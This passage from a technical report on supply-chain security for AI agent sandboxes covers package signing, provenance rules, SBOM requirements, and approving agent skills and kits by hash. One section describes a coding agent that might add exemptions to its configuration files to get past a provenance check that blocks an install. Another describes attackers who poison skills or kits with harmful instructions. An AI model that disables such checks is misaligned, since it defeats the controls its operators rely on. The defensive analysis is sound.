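Dependency confusion can also get past a signature check. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that most package signatures identify the publisher but not the registry the package came from. Suppose the customer has a private package called `corp-tools` and an attacker publishes another `corp-tools` on PyPI, correctly signed with the attacker's own identity. The check rejects the attacker's package only if the customer has recorded who should have signed `corp-tools`.

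### A test on real package attacks

The strongest evidence on provenance checks comes from packages rather than images. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional rule that rejects a version if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier version's. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and applied the rule to their 41 malicious releases.

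The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions, including all eight of the main `nx` package from August 2025. All 17 belonged to packages that had already published provenance or similar records. But the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule with the access they had. For most of the 15, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because the rule checks only that provenance exists, not which repository it names.

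A wider search found 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own approved workflows. The rule flagged none of them.

The rule also blocked legitimate software. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages from installing. One version of `semver`, a library for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of these failures. A maintainer had published that version by hand to fix a security flaw, so it lacked the provenance that earlier releases had.

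Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. The provenance rule flagged the other five, so the two together would have stopped all 41. The sample contains only attacks that somebody discovered, most within hours, so a delay would be less effective against malware that stays hidden.

### How many publishers and users take part

Estimates of how many packages have attestations vary widely because researchers count different packages. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages, 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, and 40% of the PyPI packages in a related sample. His samples included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excluded the many abandoned ones. An agent installing well-known packages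 will therefore find provenance fairly often, but not always.

Docker Content Trust lets users refuse any image tag without a valid signature, but fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub pulls rely on it. Docker will shut down the service behind it on 8 December 2026. The 0.05% figure doesn't include Cosign signatures, which don't use that service, so it doesn't measure how many images are signed overall.

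### What "content trust off" measures

Kapelinski and colleagues report in their survey of Docker Hub that 98.0% of images had content trust off. This figure almost certainly reflects a setting on the researchers' own machines rather than a property of the images.

Content trust is an option in the Docker program that downloads images, and it is off by default, according to Mirantis' *Client Enforcement with Docker Content Trust*. Dockle, one of the survey's six scanners, produced the content trust warning for 98.0% of the images. It ran without error on the same share, so practically every image it could scan received the warning. Dockle's suggested fix is to set an environment variable before downloading or building, which doesn't change the image.

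Turning the option on wouldn't have tested the signatures either, because the researchers downloaded the images by digest, and content trust accepts such requests whether or not the image is signed.

The mistake affects one of the survey's headline results, that 98.0% of images (51,853) have some misconfiguration. That is only six more than the number with the content-trust warning. Without this warning, the share would still be at least 94.1%, because that proportion of images lacked a health check, a command that tells Docker whether the program in a container is still working. A missing health check is a much weaker sign of a security problem than a missing signature would be.

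### Official requirements

Bufalino and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the US executive order on cybersecurity and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act require companies to share an SBOM with users or regulators. The US order works through federal purchasing, so the terms agencies set determine what a supplier must provide. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an SBOM for products sold in the EU that covers at least their top-level dependencies. Most of the Act's obligations apply from December 2027.

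A list of top-level dependencies would omit most of the packages in a typical image, because those dependencies bring in many others. Wang and colleagues also found that the tools couldn't fully meet a US agency's minimum requirements for SBOM contents. A supplier could therefore comply with the rules and still give customers a list that omits the library they need to know about.

### The case for and against these checks

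Sceptics can point out that signing, provenance and SBOMs don't stop the attacks most specific to agents. A harmful sentence that was in Acme's source from the start has a valid signature, an accurate build record and a normal SBOM entry. Provenance also adds less than its reputation suggests. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the attestations, using them raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points. A one-day delay, which needs no cryptography, would have stopped most of the attacks in Santos-Grueiro's sample.

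The best argument for signing is that a signature can go with the software when it is copied, so the final user can still check it. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a registry's own security stops protecting software once it passes through a mirror, a company proxy or an offline transfer. The ability to check copies matters most to companies that start many agents' sandboxes from one internal copy.

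When signing and provenance are both in force, an attacker who steals a registry password must also take over the project's build to succeed. If an attack does succeed, digests and SBOMs help the customer find every affected sandbox.

The sceptics are right about poisoned text, but the defenders have the better case on swapped images and stolen passwords. Pinning in particular takes so little effort that there is hardly a reason to skip it.

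### Enforcement that the agent can't change

An agent may have a reason to turn off a check that keeps it from finishing its task. In 37.1% of the public GitHub projects that use pnpm's rule, developers already exempt some releases from it. The exemptions are in configuration files that a coding agent can usually edit. If an installation fails, adding another exemption may look like an ordinary repair.

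The host should therefore check images, and a package proxy should check anything the agent installs later. The proxy can refuse a package that lacks the required signature or is too new, whatever the agent has written in its configuration. The sandbox's network rules must also block other package sources, or the agent can bypass the proxy.

### Records for skills, kits and instruction files

Most of these schemes were designed for packages and images, but someone can also poison a skill before publication or change it silently in an update, as *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes. Several proposals would extend the schemes to agents:

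- *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a lockfile for skills. It has fields for attestations but leaves signing to a later version.
- *InterSAGE* (2026) would have the distributor of a skill, or the provider of a tool, sign a credential tied to one particular agent.
- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds prompts, model weights and tool servers. The entry for a tool server would include its hash, permissions and signature.
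- *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) records an agent's tools, autonomy and approval steps in a form that programs can compare, so an update that removes an approval step would show up.

Signing would have stopped an outsider from replacing a skill in transit, but not the attacker who published the copied Paperclip skills and later changed them, because that attacker could have signed both versions. A list of permissions would also not reveal an update that changes only the wording. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that reviewers need to see both which component is installed and how a tool's descriptions and settings affect the agent's plans. Seeing that effect requires a person or another model to read the text.

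According to *Agentic process evidence*, an SBOM doesn't show which session introduced a change to a file, which model made it or whether a person reviewed it. A customer with records of these details could focus on reading the instruction files that an agent had changed without human review.

### Approving exact content

Docker's fix for the agent-kit flaw limits keys to approved destinations, but an update could keep the same destinations and add harmful instructions for the agent. A stricter system would also store h, the hash of the kit that the user saw, with each approval and apply one more rule:

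run kit k only if hash(k) = h

Every update would then need a new approval, but showing only the changed lines would keep the review short. A company could also have one person approve each update for everyone, after waiting a few days to see whether others find problems.

The kit's hash has to cover everything the kit brings in. If an approved kit names `acme/pytools:latest`, the kit's hash stays the same when someone moves that tag to a malicious image. The kit must therefore identify the image by digest, along with any script or instruction file it downloads when it starts.
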